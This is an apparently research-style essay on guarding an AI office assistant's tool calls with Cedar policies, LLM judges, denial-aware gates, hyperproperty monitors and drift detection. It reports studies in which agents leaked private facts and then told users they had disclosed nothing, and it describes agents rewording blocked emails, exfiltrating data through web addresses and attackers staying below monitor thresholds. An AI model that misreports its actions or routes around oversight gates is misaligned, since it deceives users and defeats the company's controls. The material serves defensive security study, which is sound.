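Constraint 5 forbids emails that contain personal data to recipients the company has not approved. It is as short in Cedar as the earlier constraints:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"email", resource)
when { !context.recipientApproved }
unless { context has personalData && !context.personalData };
```

If the schema requires `recipientApproved` for every email, the policy blocks an email to an unapproved recipient unless the surrounding program supplies `personalData` with the value false. Determining the correct value of `personalData` is the hard part.

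### Exact values, labels and judgements

The recipient's address is an exact value. It appears in the tool call, and the email service will send the message there.

The recipient's approved status is a label, which someone at the company set by putting the address on a list. The label can be wrong, for example because the address was added by mistake or the supplier has since changed hands. But it stays the same from one request to the next, and anyone who finds the error can correct it for all later emails.

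The company could also use labels for personal data, by marking the staff directory as personal and tracking everything the assistant copies from it, much as FORGE and Tether track confidential data. This would catch a home address that the assistant looked up, but not one that the user typed in.

Pattern matching can also miss private information and flag harmless text. A Rego rule that searches emails for phone numbers would miss the health information in "Priya can't sign for the delivery because she starts chemotherapy on Monday", but would flag the printer's own switchboard number. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that purely programmatic rules cannot express many of the judgements that security depends on.

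The remaining option is to have a judge read the email. *AgentTrust* (2026) compared judges with exact rules on a set of attacks that mostly depended on meaning. The rules were right 48.1 percent of the time, while the four judges scored between 83.6 and 85.2 percent. On 630 other actions, of a kind the rules already handled well, the rules alone missed 6.1 percent of violations. Adding a judge that intervened only when it was confident reduced this to 0.9 percent, and false blocks stayed at 2.1 percent.

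### Whether the action is what the user wanted

Some companies would also like a gate to check intent. Fatmi (2026) argues in *Faramesh* that a check at the point of execution can guarantee that an action was authorized, but not that the agent was right to intend it.

Faramesh reduces each proposed action to a standard form that includes the actor, operation, resource and parameters. It discards the prompt and the model's explanation. Its gate then permits, defers or denies the action based on this form, the policy and the state of the system. The same inputs always give the same decision, so an auditor can replay it. Fatmi leaves intent and interpreting meaning out of scope because enforcing them would break both this guarantee and the guarantee that no action bypasses the gate.

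The limit also follows from the earlier condition on attributes. Suppose one user asks the assistant to pay Marlow Print's $320 invoice, and another asks it only to summarise the invoice. If the assistant pays in both cases, the two payments could have the same standard form, and the gate would then have to return the same decision for both.

The argument from replay is weaker. A program can ask a judge once, record the answer and pass it to the policy as an attribute. An auditor can then reproduce the decision, although this does not show that the judge was right. Faramesh also has to do some interpreting, because differently worded proposals with the same effect must produce the same standard form. In one of Fatmi's examples, an English sentence and two differently worded tool calls all become the same deployment request.

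Recording the intent in advance helps only if the record is correct. Suppose the user says "pay Marlow", meaning Marlow Print, and the assistant picks Marlow Paints. The execution grants that Wu and colleagues propose would stop anyone from changing the recipient later, but they acknowledge that the scheme cannot detect that the original choice was wrong.

In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue that no check on intent can be definitive. A company can confirm afterwards whether a payment stayed within budget, but nobody can observe what the user had in mind, and later feedback is influenced by the outcome. They want systems to report a pass or fail for the rules and, separately, an explicitly uncertain estimate for intent. They also criticise the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard from Mastercard and Google. The standard uses cryptography to fix the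 amount, merchant and time window of a purchase, but it carries the user's open-ended instructions without enforcing them.

This is slightly overstated, since a user who wanted Marlow Print can say plainly that Marlow Paints was wrong. The argument is stronger for a request such as "sort out the printing", where the user may never have decided the details. It is weaker against constraint 5, because a privacy officer can read a sample of emails, mark the ones that contain personal data and measure how often the judge is wrong.

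### Missed violations and false blocks

A judge usually returns a risk score, and the gate blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the share of violations that the gate lets through (the miss rate) but increases the share of acceptable actions that it blocks (the false-block rate).

Suppose a judge rates emails to unapproved recipients as low, medium or high risk, with these results:

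| Judge's rating | Emails with personal data | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| low | 5% | 80% |
| medium | 25% | 15% |
| high | 70% | 5% |

If the gate blocks only emails rated high, it misses 30 percent of violations and stops 5 percent of harmless emails. If it also blocks those rated medium, it misses 5 percent of violations and stops 20 percent of harmless emails, and it can catch the remaining violations only by blocking every email.

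Ray proves that when the information available to a rule is fixed, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate. In this example, the rule's only input is the rating, so it can choose only how often to block each one. It should start with the high rating, which is the strongest sign of a violation. A high rating is 14 times as common among violations as among harmless emails, a medium rating about 1.7 times as common, and a low rating one-sixteenth as common. The general result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians have used since 1933.

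A better policy language therefore cannot improve on the limit. The company needs better information, such as the results of searching its customer database for the names in the email. Ray adds that more information never makes the best possible rule worse, although it can confuse a particular judge whose prompt is fixed.

A test of 123 pairs of tool calls shows how much the choice of judge matters. Each pair contained two identical calls, one instructed by the user and the other by untrusted tool output. When shown where the instruction came from, a judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized call a higher risk score in 116 pairs, while a judge with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest.

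The gate could also ask the user about medium ratings instead of blocking them, but if it asks often, users may start approving requests without reading them, a problem AWS warns about. Bhatia and Neuman suggest setting the threshold mainly by whether the action can be undone, so sending an email would need a stricter threshold than saving a draft.

### Ten chances to miss

A miss rate that seems low for one email can be high for a whole run. Suppose the assistant proposes ten emails that all violate constraint 5, and the gate misses each with a probability of 5 percent, independently of the others. The probability that it catches all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so at least one gets out about 40 percent of the time. In general, for miss rate β and *H* violating steps, the probability of at least one miss is

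1 − (1 − β)^*H*.

To keep the chance of missing at least one of ten violating steps at 5 percent, the miss rate for each step has to be about 0.5 percent. The judge in the table could reach that rate only by also blocking most of the emails it rates low, which would raise its false-block rate to about 92 percent.

Most runs contain far fewer violations. If each of the ten emails has a 10 percent chance of being a violation, the probability of at least one miss falls to about 5 percent. Misses also may not be independent. A judge that misses a medical detail in one email will probably miss it in the next, so the misses may be concentrated in a few runs. Ray also found that small changes to the text given to a judge can raise its miss rate.

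### Why 23 judges blocked everything

Ray describes a way to set the threshold from examples. The company collects violations and has the judge score them. With 99 examples and a target miss rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score, so the gate misses at most four of the examples. If new violations resemble the examples, the gate will miss at most 5 percent of them on average.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 items from AgentDojo, the test suite for planted instructions. The chance that a judge scored a random violation above a random harmless item ranged from 66 to 86 percent, and larger models were not consistently better. With a 5 percent target, the method made all 23 judges block everything.

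This reveals little about the judges, because only 35 of the items were violations and each calibration used about half of them. The method needs at least 19 violations for a 5 percent target, and with fewer it can't let anything through. To cover ten violating steps, it would divide the target by ten and need at least 199, unless the company calibrated on whole runs. A company that wants this guarantee for constraint 5 therefore has to find or write many emails that violate the constraint.

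At a 10 percent target, the method sets a threshold, but it can block many harmless items. The judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1 percent of violations and blocked 78 percent of harmless items. The 132 items were bare instructions, without the tool calls or earlier messages that a gate would normally have. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, another judge met the same target with only 3 percent false blocks. That set was small and apparently easier, so the false-block rate for an office assistant could be anywhere between 3 and 78 percent.

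### What the agent does after a denial

These tests score each item separately. In a real run, a denial goes back into the agent's prompt and may change its next proposal.

Suppose two assistants each try to email a customer's home address to a courier that the company has not approved. Without a gate, both emails go out and the logs look the same. With a gate, one assistant stops and tells the user, while the other rewords the email and tries again. If the gate's judge has an independent 5 percent chance of missing each version, three attempts raise the chance of a leak to about 14 percent. Ray proves that tests without the gate, even combined with the judge's error rates, cannot in general determine how well the gate will work, because they don't show what the agent does when blocked.

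A gate can block fewer acceptable proposals without letting more violations through if it keeps a record of its own denials. Ray gives a two-step example in which the agent makes a second proposal after a denial. The judge gives every second proposal the same score, but the second proposal is a violation 60 percent of the time if the first looked risky and 2 percent of the time if it did not. When the chance of letting a violation through is held at 5 percent, the best gate with memory blocks an average of 0.55 acceptable proposals per run, compared with 1.14 for the best gate with a fixed threshold. A Cedar policy could use the same information if a program stored the first score as session state.

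Ray also ran a complete agent on AgentDojo with two gates. The agent and both judges were small open models, and each condition covered 949 runs:

| | No gate | Lighter gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also blocked 78 percent of calls, and many gates that block that many would stop about as many attacks. Its drawback is clearest in the 560 runs of office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. It blocked 85 percent of the calls there, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4 to 16.3 percent. The lighter gate's effect on attacks across the whole test could be due to chance.

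To look for the effect of denials, Ray repeated 389 runs with and without a gate and compared them one by one. In the comparison for the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes from the attacks that succeeded only with a gate that blocking changes what the agent does later. Some of them may be due to ordinary variation, because the same runs without a gate produced 45 successful attacks the first time and 38 the second. The proof about testing does not depend on these numbers.

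Denials do not always reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), checking each tool call before it ran cut unsafe executions by 33 percent without affecting task completion. The live agents that Hong and colleagues tested did not complete fewer tasks either.

A correct denial can still cause losses if it comes halfway through a job. In an example from Bhatia and Neuman, an assistant pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history. The gate stops the process, the application lapses and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated or decided to hand over the records. The company can reduce such losses by checking the later steps before the first payment, or by asking the user when a refusal would waste money already spent.

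### Google's plain-language policies

Google sells a judge of this kind as semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026. According to Google Cloud's documentation, an administrator writes rules in ordinary English, for one tool or for everything an agent does. A language model reads these rules each time the agent's model proposes a tool call, and the system does not translate them into a policy language.

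For constraint 5, the rule might be "Disallow emails that contain personal data to recipients who are not on the approved list." When the assistant's model proposes an email, Google's gateway intercepts the response before it reaches the assistant. The gateway then sends the judge the proposed call, the rules, the user's request, the conversation so far and the list of tools. The judge returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. If the answer is "deny", the gateway replaces the proposed call with a denial message, so the assistant has no call to carry out.

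The judge also checks whether the call matches what the user asked for, unless a company turns this check off. If the user asks for a summary of the calendar and the model proposes sending an email, the judge should deny the call even if no rule mentions email.

Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* quotes Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google: "Because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary." Sehrawat recommends trying the rules in dry-run mode first and keeping other controls in place. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, this mode logs each verdict and its reason but blocks nothing, much like AgentCore's log-only mode. The service does not support streamed responses, in which a model sends its output piece by piece.

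The documentation does not give miss or false-block rates, so a company has to measure them on its own emails. It advises against vague rules, because the judge handles "$50 limit" better than "reasonable" or "too expensive". But Cedar can enforce a rule that gives an exact number without using a judge. Google Cloud presents the service as an addition to access control, and classifies approval limits based on an employee's role as attribute-based rules.

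One of Google Cloud's examples shows why the source of a fact still matters. A rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval. The user writes that a vice president has approved the $50,000 budget. The judge allows the campaign because the conversation now documents an approval, so the user has in effect supplied the attribute. If a false claim would do serious harm, the company should look up the approval in its own records and pass the result to an exact policy, as the airline gates did when customers lied about their bookings.

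The same division can work for constraint 5. Cedar checks the recipient against the approved list, and the program has a judge assess the email's text only if the recipient isn't on it. If 90 percent of harmless emails go to approved recipients, a judge that wrongly blocks 20 percent of the rest blocks only 2 percent of all harmless emails.

Google uses a similar mixture in its Gemini agent. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* (2026) describes models that screen incoming content for planted instructions. Because no detector catches every attempt, fixed rules also limit which web addresses the agent may open. For constraint 5, the equivalent would be a fixed template for emails to unapproved recipients. The assistant would choose a date and a time, and a program would write the rest, so no field could hold a home address.

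## Are there constraints that no single run can reveal?

Constraint 6 requires the assistant to offer the same meeting times whatever the reason a slot is busy. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, study nearly the same rule. Their scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Two of its runs might look like this:

| | Run A | Run B |
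|---|---|---|
| Request | find a time for a team meeting | find a time for a team meeting |
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Entry in slot 9 | ordinary meeting | confidential interview |
| Offer | slot 10 | slot 11 |

Neither run is wrong on its own. Both slots are free, and the offer includes no reason for choosing one over the other. In run B the assistant may have left the user time to recover from the interview. But comparing the runs shows that the offer depends on the entry in slot 9, because nothing else differs. A colleague who usually gets slot 10 could infer something about that entry from being offered slot 11.

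### Constraints on sets of runs

A constraint on single runs divides traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a system complies if every trace it can produce is acceptable. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced hyperproperties, which instead divide whole sets of traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Let *T* be the set of all traces the assistant can produce. In its strictest form, constraint 6 accepts *T* if, for all traces *t* and *u* in *T*,

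request(*t*) = request(*u*) and free(*t*) = free(*u*) implies offer(*t*) = offer(*u*).

The set containing only run A passes this test, and so does the set containing only run B, but the set containing both fails. No list of acceptable traces can give these results, because it would have to include both A and B, and would then also accept an assistant that produces both.

Two finite runs are enough to prove a violation, where an ordinary safety property needs only one, so Clarkson and Schneider would call this constraint a 2-safety hyperproperty. They prove that a checker can treat any 2-safety hyperproperty of a system as an ordinary safety property of two copies running side by side. Pandey and colleagues use this in AL-SYNTH, a program that gives an SMT solver two copies of a simple scheduling workflow. The solver searches for two runs with the same request and free slots but different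 offers, and finds a pair like A and B.

This is the same kind of search that Cedar's solver runs over policies. It needs a formula for everything that affects the offer, and nobody has such a formula for a language model. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a defence for tool-using agents, similarly points out that checking the code an agent calls may not show how the agent chooses the inputs to that code.

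### Why a monitor of single runs detects nothing

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which judges each trace separately and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of this constraint. The proof is short:

1. Take any trace *t*, and consider an assistant that can produce only *t*.
2. The only trace to compare with *t* is *t* itself, which has the same offer, so this assistant complies.
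3. A monitor that flags *t* would therefore raise a false alarm on this assistant.
4. A monitor without false alarms can't flag *t*, and *t* could be any trace, so it flags nothing.

The result holds whether the monitor is a Cedar policy or a very capable model, even if it can read the calendar entry.

The argument also applies to more realistic assistants than one that can produce only one trace. An assistant that always offers the earliest free slot produces run A, and one that always offers the latest produces run B. Both comply because they ignore the reason, so a monitor that flags either run will sometimes flag a compliant assistant. The monitor could avoid this if it had information that the assistant it is monitoring offers slot 11 only after interviews, but someone would have to compare runs to learn that.

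The theorem matters only if the assistant has some freedom in what it offers. Pandey and colleagues' exact condition is that there are two traces that agree on the request and the free slots but differ in the offer. If the company's other rules already exclude all such pairs, an ordinary gate is enough. Suppose the company requires the assistant to offer the two earliest free slots. A gate can work out those slots from the calendar and block any other offer, so the reason cannot affect the offer. However, the assistant can then no longer use its judgement about which times are convenient.

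Someone also has to decide which differences count. Pandey and colleagues compare the slots offered, any reason or label attached, the level of detail and the recipient. Constraint 6 covers only times, so two emails that offer slot 10 in different words comply with it. A company worried about everything a colleague might infer would have to compare the wording too.

### Assistants that choose at random

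The strict form of constraint 6 forbids too much. An assistant that tosses a coin to choose between slots 10 and 11 breaks it, although the toss reveals nothing about the calendar. For agents that act at random, Pandey and colleagues therefore suggest requiring instead that the probability of each offer not depend on the reason.

A monitor can't tell from a single run whether an assistant meets this requirement. The coin-tossing assistant offers slot 10 half the time. Another might offer it 90 percent of the time after an ordinary meeting and 10 percent of the time after an interview. When the monitor sees an offer of slot 10, either assistant could have made it, but only the second should trigger an alarm.

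Comparing many runs helps, but it gives only statistical evidence. If the assistant offers slot 10 in 90 percent of runs with one reason and 10 percent with the other, the difference shows up within a few dozen runs. If the rates are 50 and 51 percent, a standard test needs about 39,000 runs with each reason to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs is enough for every possible assistant, because the difference can always be smaller. *PACE* uses a standard with a tolerance, under which two situations that differ only in a secret should produce outputs that an observer can barely tell apart. A company can test for a difference of a given size. *PACE* treats the standard as a yardstick and does not claim to meet it.

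### Nine judges, shown one run or two

Pandey and colleagues also tested whether language models can detect the violation. Nine models first judged ten versions of the scheduling example one step at a time, three times each. Eight never blocked anything in the 30 cases. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in three of them, but it also blocked one of 30 harmless controls, so those blocks probably reflected general caution. All nine blocked an obvious violation, forwarding information to an outsider, every time.

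The same models then judged both runs together. Eight detected the violation in all 30 cases, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17. Comparing the runs therefore makes the violation visible, but a weaker judge may still miss it. The researchers report no results for pairs of harmless runs, so the test doesn't show how often comparison would raise false alarms.

They also built the workflow in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. Its gate checked tool permissions, the purpose of the task, the origin of the data and the user's consent, and it allowed all three steps in both runs. According to their published designs, six existing safeguards have the same gap because none compares runs.

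### Do agents reveal secrets through their choices?

The theorem is about monitors and doesn't establish how often agents break the constraint. Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the scheduling task, keeping the free slots fixed and changing only the hidden reason. They found no leaks in 80 episodes, which puts the leak rate below 3.7 percent with 95 percent confidence for tasks like these.

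Reading the outputs showed that both conditions offered identical slots. The first analysis had reported a significant leak because its program counted a word whose phrasing happened to differ between the two conditions.

In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found far more leaks in a different setting, where agents learned a private fact on one website and then did a task on another. In one example, the user has told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website. The user asks it to look up their role in a trade union, then register them for a community event. The event's website offers registration through several organisations, including the union, or without one, and registering without one works equally well.

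Across six models and 7,630 sessions, agents chose the option that matched the secret 61.1 percent of the time. They chose the neutral option in 31.2 percent of sessions, compared with 87.2 percent when they had not learned the secret. In 1,383 sessions, agents had noted in their memory that they must not share the information, but they still revealed the secret in 57 percent of those sessions. After about a third of the leaks, they told the user that they had disclosed nothing.

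Shahriar and colleagues needed the sessions without a secret for the same reason Pandey and colleagues needed pairs. An agent that picks the union might always prefer it, so one matching choice does not show that the secret influenced the agent.

The two results are compatible because the options on the event website name the possible secrets, and an agent that tries to be helpful will see the user's union as the relevant one. A slot number has no such connection to an interview. The websites were simple and artificial, so the 61 percent is not an estimate for ordinary browsing, but it is a good reason not to rely on a model's discretion. A gate could prevent many of these leaks by blocking every option that names an organisation. This would also block some harmless choices, but that matters little when a neutral option completes the task.

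### A leak that a running total can stop

Pandey and colleagues' other experiment looks similar but concerns a different kind of constraint. The user consents to the agent sharing a limited amount of calendar information. Each disclosure is acceptable, but the total may exceed the limit. They ran the open model Qwen3-30B 60 times under each of three conditions:

| Gate | Runs that exceeded the user's consent |
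|---|---|
| none | 22 of 60 |
| checks each action against the purpose of the task | 20 of 60 |
| tracks the total disclosed so far | 0 of 60 |

The gate that tracked the total blocked none of the 120 control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a gate.

This failure happens within one run, at the disclosure that takes the total over the limit. The constraint is therefore a safety property, like constraint 2, and a Cedar policy can enforce it with a stored total. A stored record of run A's earlier steps would not help with constraint 6, because whether run A violates it depends on what the assistant would have offered if the calendar entry had been different.

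### Comparing, blocking and withholding

A company that accepts false alarms can block every offer once the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar. Constraint 3 already works this way for confidential files. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) considered such a rule for FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels confidential data and tracks where it goes. The labels stop an agent from copying a secret into an email, but an observer could still infer something from the agent's decisions, such as the order of its tool calls. Costa and colleagues judged a rule that also prevents this too restrictive, because it would forbid almost every publicly visible action after a confidential read. Under such a rule, a scheduling assistant that reads the whole calendar could never offer a time.

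Instead of blocking everything, the company can compare runs offline, as in the audit of Claude, by changing the reasons in test calendars and checking whether the offers differ. This may find a problem but doesn't prevent it.

Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, developed monitors that compare runs as they happen, either in parallel or one after another with earlier runs stored in memory. For constraint 6, stored real runs are a poor substitute for a test. The same request and the same free slots may never occur twice, and on any given Tuesday slot 9 has only one entry, so the company has to create the second run itself.

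*MELON* (2025) shows that this can be done while an agent works. To detect planted instructions, it runs the agent a second time with the user's task replaced by a neutral one. If both runs produce similar tool calls, the calls probably came from the planted text. For constraint 6, a program could replace every reason in the calendar with "busy", run the assistant again and check whether the offers differ.

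The program should always send the offer from the second run, which makes the first run unnecessary. If it refused whenever the two runs differed, the colleague would get an answer when slot 9 holds an ordinary meeting and a refusal when it holds an interview, so the refusal would reveal the reason.

Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, proposed running an ordinary program once for each level of secrecy, so that the public output comes from a run that never received the secrets. A later article, *Secure multi-execution* (2016), describes guarantees that public outputs do not depend on secret inputs and that a program that was already secure keeps its original behaviour. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) explains that researchers change the program instead of checking it because no method, whether it inspects the code or watches it run, can identify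 all the programs that leak and only those. Making the leak impossible is therefore the only way to avoid false alarms.

An attribute-based policy can help with this, because it can control what the assistant reads. The company could provide one tool that returns only free and busy slots and another that returns the full entries. The second tool sets a session attribute, and Cedar allows offers only from sessions without it:

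```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"offerTimes", resource)
unless { context has knowsReasons && !context.knowsReasons };
```

The policy is as strict as the rule that Costa and colleagues rejected, but it interferes less with the work here because the assistant can schedule a meeting without knowing the reasons. A program should start a fresh session for every scheduling request and pass on only the request and the free slots. If the assistant writes the handover, it might add a hint such as "avoid early Tuesday". The company must also keep the reasons out of the new session's memory and other tools, since an email about the interview reveals as much as the calendar.

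FIDES withholds information more selectively. It stores confidential results in variables that the main model cannot read but can pass to other tools by name. If the main model needs information from a variable, a separate model without tools can extract it in a restricted form, such as yes or no. With the policy checks switched off, an agent using this design performed 6.3 percent worse than a basic agent. Even a yes-or-no answer can break constraint 6, though. Answering "Is slot 9 busy?" is safe, but answering "Could the user move the entry in slot 9?" reveals something about why the slot is busy.

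A good human secretary would use the answer to that second question, knowing that a lunch can move and an interview can't. An assistant that never learns the reasons can't make such judgements. The company has to accept this loss, because the offers can't benefit from the reasons without depending on them.

### Rates and gradual change

Some constraints apply to many runs without comparing alternatives. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of average response time. If every response must take no more than a second, one slow response is a violation. But if only the average over all runs must be below a second, no finite number of slow runs proves a violation, because enough quick ones could still bring the average down.

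Companies usually set such limits for a fixed period, which makes them easier to check. The company can treat all the week's runs as one long trace, as it did for the daily total, and keep counts between sessions:

| Constraint on many runs | What to store | What a gate can do |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20 outside emails a day | one count | block the 21st |
| At most 10 percent of this week's payments so far go to new suppliers | two counts | block a payment that would exceed the share |
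| Answer 95 percent of requests within an hour | two counts | report a shortfall |
| Refuse applicants from two groups at similar rates | four counts | report a gap |
| Keep the usual mix of tool calls | one count per tool | block or report, with some false alarms |

Early on Monday, the second constraint would block any payment to a new supplier, because even one would be more than 10 percent of the payments so far. The company might therefore apply it only after the first 20 payments. The third constraint fails because the assistant acts too little, and a gate can't make it answer.

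Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a system called RiskGate for the last two kinds. They are concerned with agents that remain fully authorized while their behaviour changes, perhaps because of a new model or an edited prompt. RiskGate keeps the frequencies of recent tool calls and of transaction outcomes, over the last 200 and 300 events respectively. It compares each set of recent frequencies *p* with a reference set *q* using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

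D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*k*) log₂ (*p*(*k*) / *q*(*k*)).

The sum runs over the categories *k*, such as the different tools. The result is zero if the frequencies are the same and grows as they move apart. For the office assistant it might look like this:

| Tool | Reference | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| read a file | 70% | 65% | 50% |
| send an email | 20% | 22% | 30% |
| make a payment | 10% | 13% | 20% |
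| Divergence | | 0.01 bits | 0.13 bits |

RiskGate blocks an action when the divergence exceeds a threshold, which is 0.085 bits in one of Marín and Chaudhary's examples. It sets the threshold by simulating 5,000 windows of ordinary behaviour, so that chance alone triggers an alarm in at most 1 percent of checks. An agent that makes thousands of calls can still trigger many false alarms at that rate. A real change in behaviour may also be harmless, as when the assistant pays more invoices at the end of the month.

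Marín and Chaudhary argue that Open Policy Agent and Cedar cannot express cumulative limits unless an outside program supplies the totals. But an outside program usually does supply them, and that is enough to handle one of the paper's main examples. In it, an attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same account to stay below a $5,000 approval limit. The drift measure reaches only 0.002 bits after four transfers, and RiskGate catches the fraud with a separate rule for three or more transfers that are each below the limit but together exceed it. Cedar can test the same condition using a stored count and sum. The transfers meet that condition by the third one, although RiskGate blocks only the fifth in the example.

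Marín and Chaudhary's example about bias is harder for any gate to catch, because no single decision breaks a rule. A system that pre-approves loans gradually blocks more applications from a minority group, until it blocks 38 percent of them, compared with 12 percent for everyone else. RiskGate responds to the growing gap at application 300, while a standard significance test would not have detected it until about application 408. Both detection points are calculated from assumed numbers, and Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection or false-alarm rates.

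A program could calculate that gap from four stored counts and pass it to Cedar as an attribute. It is harder to decide what Cedar should do with application 301. Blocking it would widen the gap if the applicant is from the minority, and otherwise would narrow the gap only by treating another person unfairly. The remedy is to change how the system judges applications. RiskGate can tighten its own thresholds automatically, but it leaves loosening them to a person.

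An attacker who knows the thresholds can also stay below them. RiskGate's drift measure counts tool calls by type and does not include their destinations, as Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge. If the assistant makes its usual number of payments but sends them to a thief's account, the frequencies do not change. A Cedar policy that permits payments only to approved accounts would block the first such payment.

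## Do the impossibility theorems show that no finite policy can suffice?

A finite rule can cover an unlimited number of cases. Constraint 1, for example, settles every payment that anyone could propose by comparing the amount with 500. There are several arguments, some based on famous theorems, that no finite set of rules can govern an agent whose possible behaviour is endless. Most of the mathematics behind them is sound, but it is about other tasks, such as judging a program from its code or proving facts about a piece of text. Such a theorem matters to a company only if the company has given its gate that task.

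### More constraints than policies

A policy is a finite text, so all the policies in a language can be put in one infinite list, ordered by length and then alphabetically. No list can include every constraint. If we number the finite traces *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ and so on, we can define a constraint *D* that permits *t*ᵢ exactly when policy *i* forbids it. *D* differs from each policy *i* on trace *t*ᵢ, so no policy in the language expresses *D*.

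The argument goes back to Georg Cantor. Tomás Pérez-Acle applies it to rules for AI agents in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, using one language for permissions and another for prohibitions. The constraints missing from the list vastly outnumber those on it, and allowing infinite traces adds more missing constraints.

English has the same limit. Staff handbooks, contracts and laws are all finite texts, so almost all the missing constraints are ones that no company could state, let alone want. *D* is an exception because it is defined above, but another language can express it. If every policy on the list always gives an answer, an ordinary program can compute *D* and pass the result to Cedar as an attribute. Pérez-Acle likewise cautions that although each language lacks some constraint, no single constraint is missing from every language, and that the argument does not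 produce a missing constraint of practical interest.

A smaller result in the same paper is more useful, because it shows what a language lacks. If a policy can test only whether an amount is at least some fixed number, it cannot express "even amounts only". A finite policy contains finitely many of these cutoffs and treats all amounts above the largest one alike. A longer policy has the same limit, but adding a test for whether an amount is even solves the problem.

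### Judging a program from its code

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can read the code of an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has the property. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) applies this to agents by treating a program as a function from inputs to an output and a trace of effects, such as emails and database writes. The theorem then applies to whether a program's effects comply with a policy, unless all programs comply or none do.

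The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program. A checker may still succeed on a restricted language, as Cedar's solver does on Cedar policies, or return "unknown" in hard cases.

McCann also concludes that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy, unless the programs are restricted. That conclusion assumes the monitor has to answer before the program requests the action. No general method can predict whether a program searching for the solution to an equation will ever go on to request a $620 payment, but a gate only has to refuse the request if it arrives.

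Under McCann's own remedy, programs may compute anything, but they can only describe the effects they want, as structured data, and a single boundary checks each description before carrying out the effect. McCann explains that Rice's theorem does not apply because the boundary examines the declared action and ignores the program that produced it. But this is a runtime check on the next action of an arbitrary program, which the earlier claim seemed to rule out. McCann avoids the contradiction by defining a monitor that can block effects as "a governance boundary". By that definition, Amazon's gateway is a boundary too, at least for the tool calls that pass through it.

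An example in the paper also has little to do with Rice's theorem. An agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, but a filter checks only its emails. The agent puts sensitive data into a web address and opens the page. The filter does not cover that route, so this is a failure of complete mediation. Routing the browser through McCann's boundary helps only if the policy there can detect the data. If the policy checks only whether the agent may browse, it allows the request and the data still leaves. McCann acknowledges that the boundary will enforce a bad policy exactly as written.

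McCann calculates that if a monitor covers 99 percent of the routes to an effect, an agent has a 63 percent chance of taking at least one uncovered action in 100. The formula, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, assumes that each action independently has a 1 percent chance of being uncovered. A routine job may never use the uncovered route, but an attacker who knows about it will use it on the first attempt. In both cases the company should close the route. McCann thinks that nobody can add a boundary that closes such routes to an existing system as an extra layer, which seems too strong. Moving the payment service's key from the agent to a gateway closes the direct route to that service, regardless of the agent's code.

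### "Solve this puzzle, then open the safe"

Rice's theorem matters more when the agent writes scripts and the gate must approve each one from its text. Pérez-Acle studies this case, in which a gatekeeper reads a program and may let it run only if a rulebook certifies it. Each certificate must be finite, machine-checkable evidence, and a sound rulebook never certifies an unsafe program. In the simplest version, the only forbidden act is opening a safe.

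For any puzzle whose solutions a computer can search for, there is a program that runs the search and takes a forbidden action if it finds a solution. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. If a rulebook had certificates for all safe programs and no others, the gatekeeper could search for a solution and a certificate at the same time. One search would eventually succeed, showing whether the puzzle has a solution. Because this would work for every such puzzle, it would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

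One program of this kind checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which the paper describes as an open problem. Pérez-Acle ran a version for up to a million steps and it never opened the safe, but this is no evidence about what it would do in later steps.

The paper extends the result to two other rules:

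| Rule for a program | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| It never opens the safe | yes | no |
| It publishes the same report whichever of two secrets it receives | no | no |
| It eventually answers every customer | no | no |
| Any of these within a fixed number of steps | yes | yes |

The second rule resembles constraint 6, where two finished runs with different offers prove a violation. Violations of the second rule are harder to prove because one run may publish something while the other has published nothing, and an observer cannot tell whether that other run has stopped or is only slow.

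### A safe program that the rulebook misses

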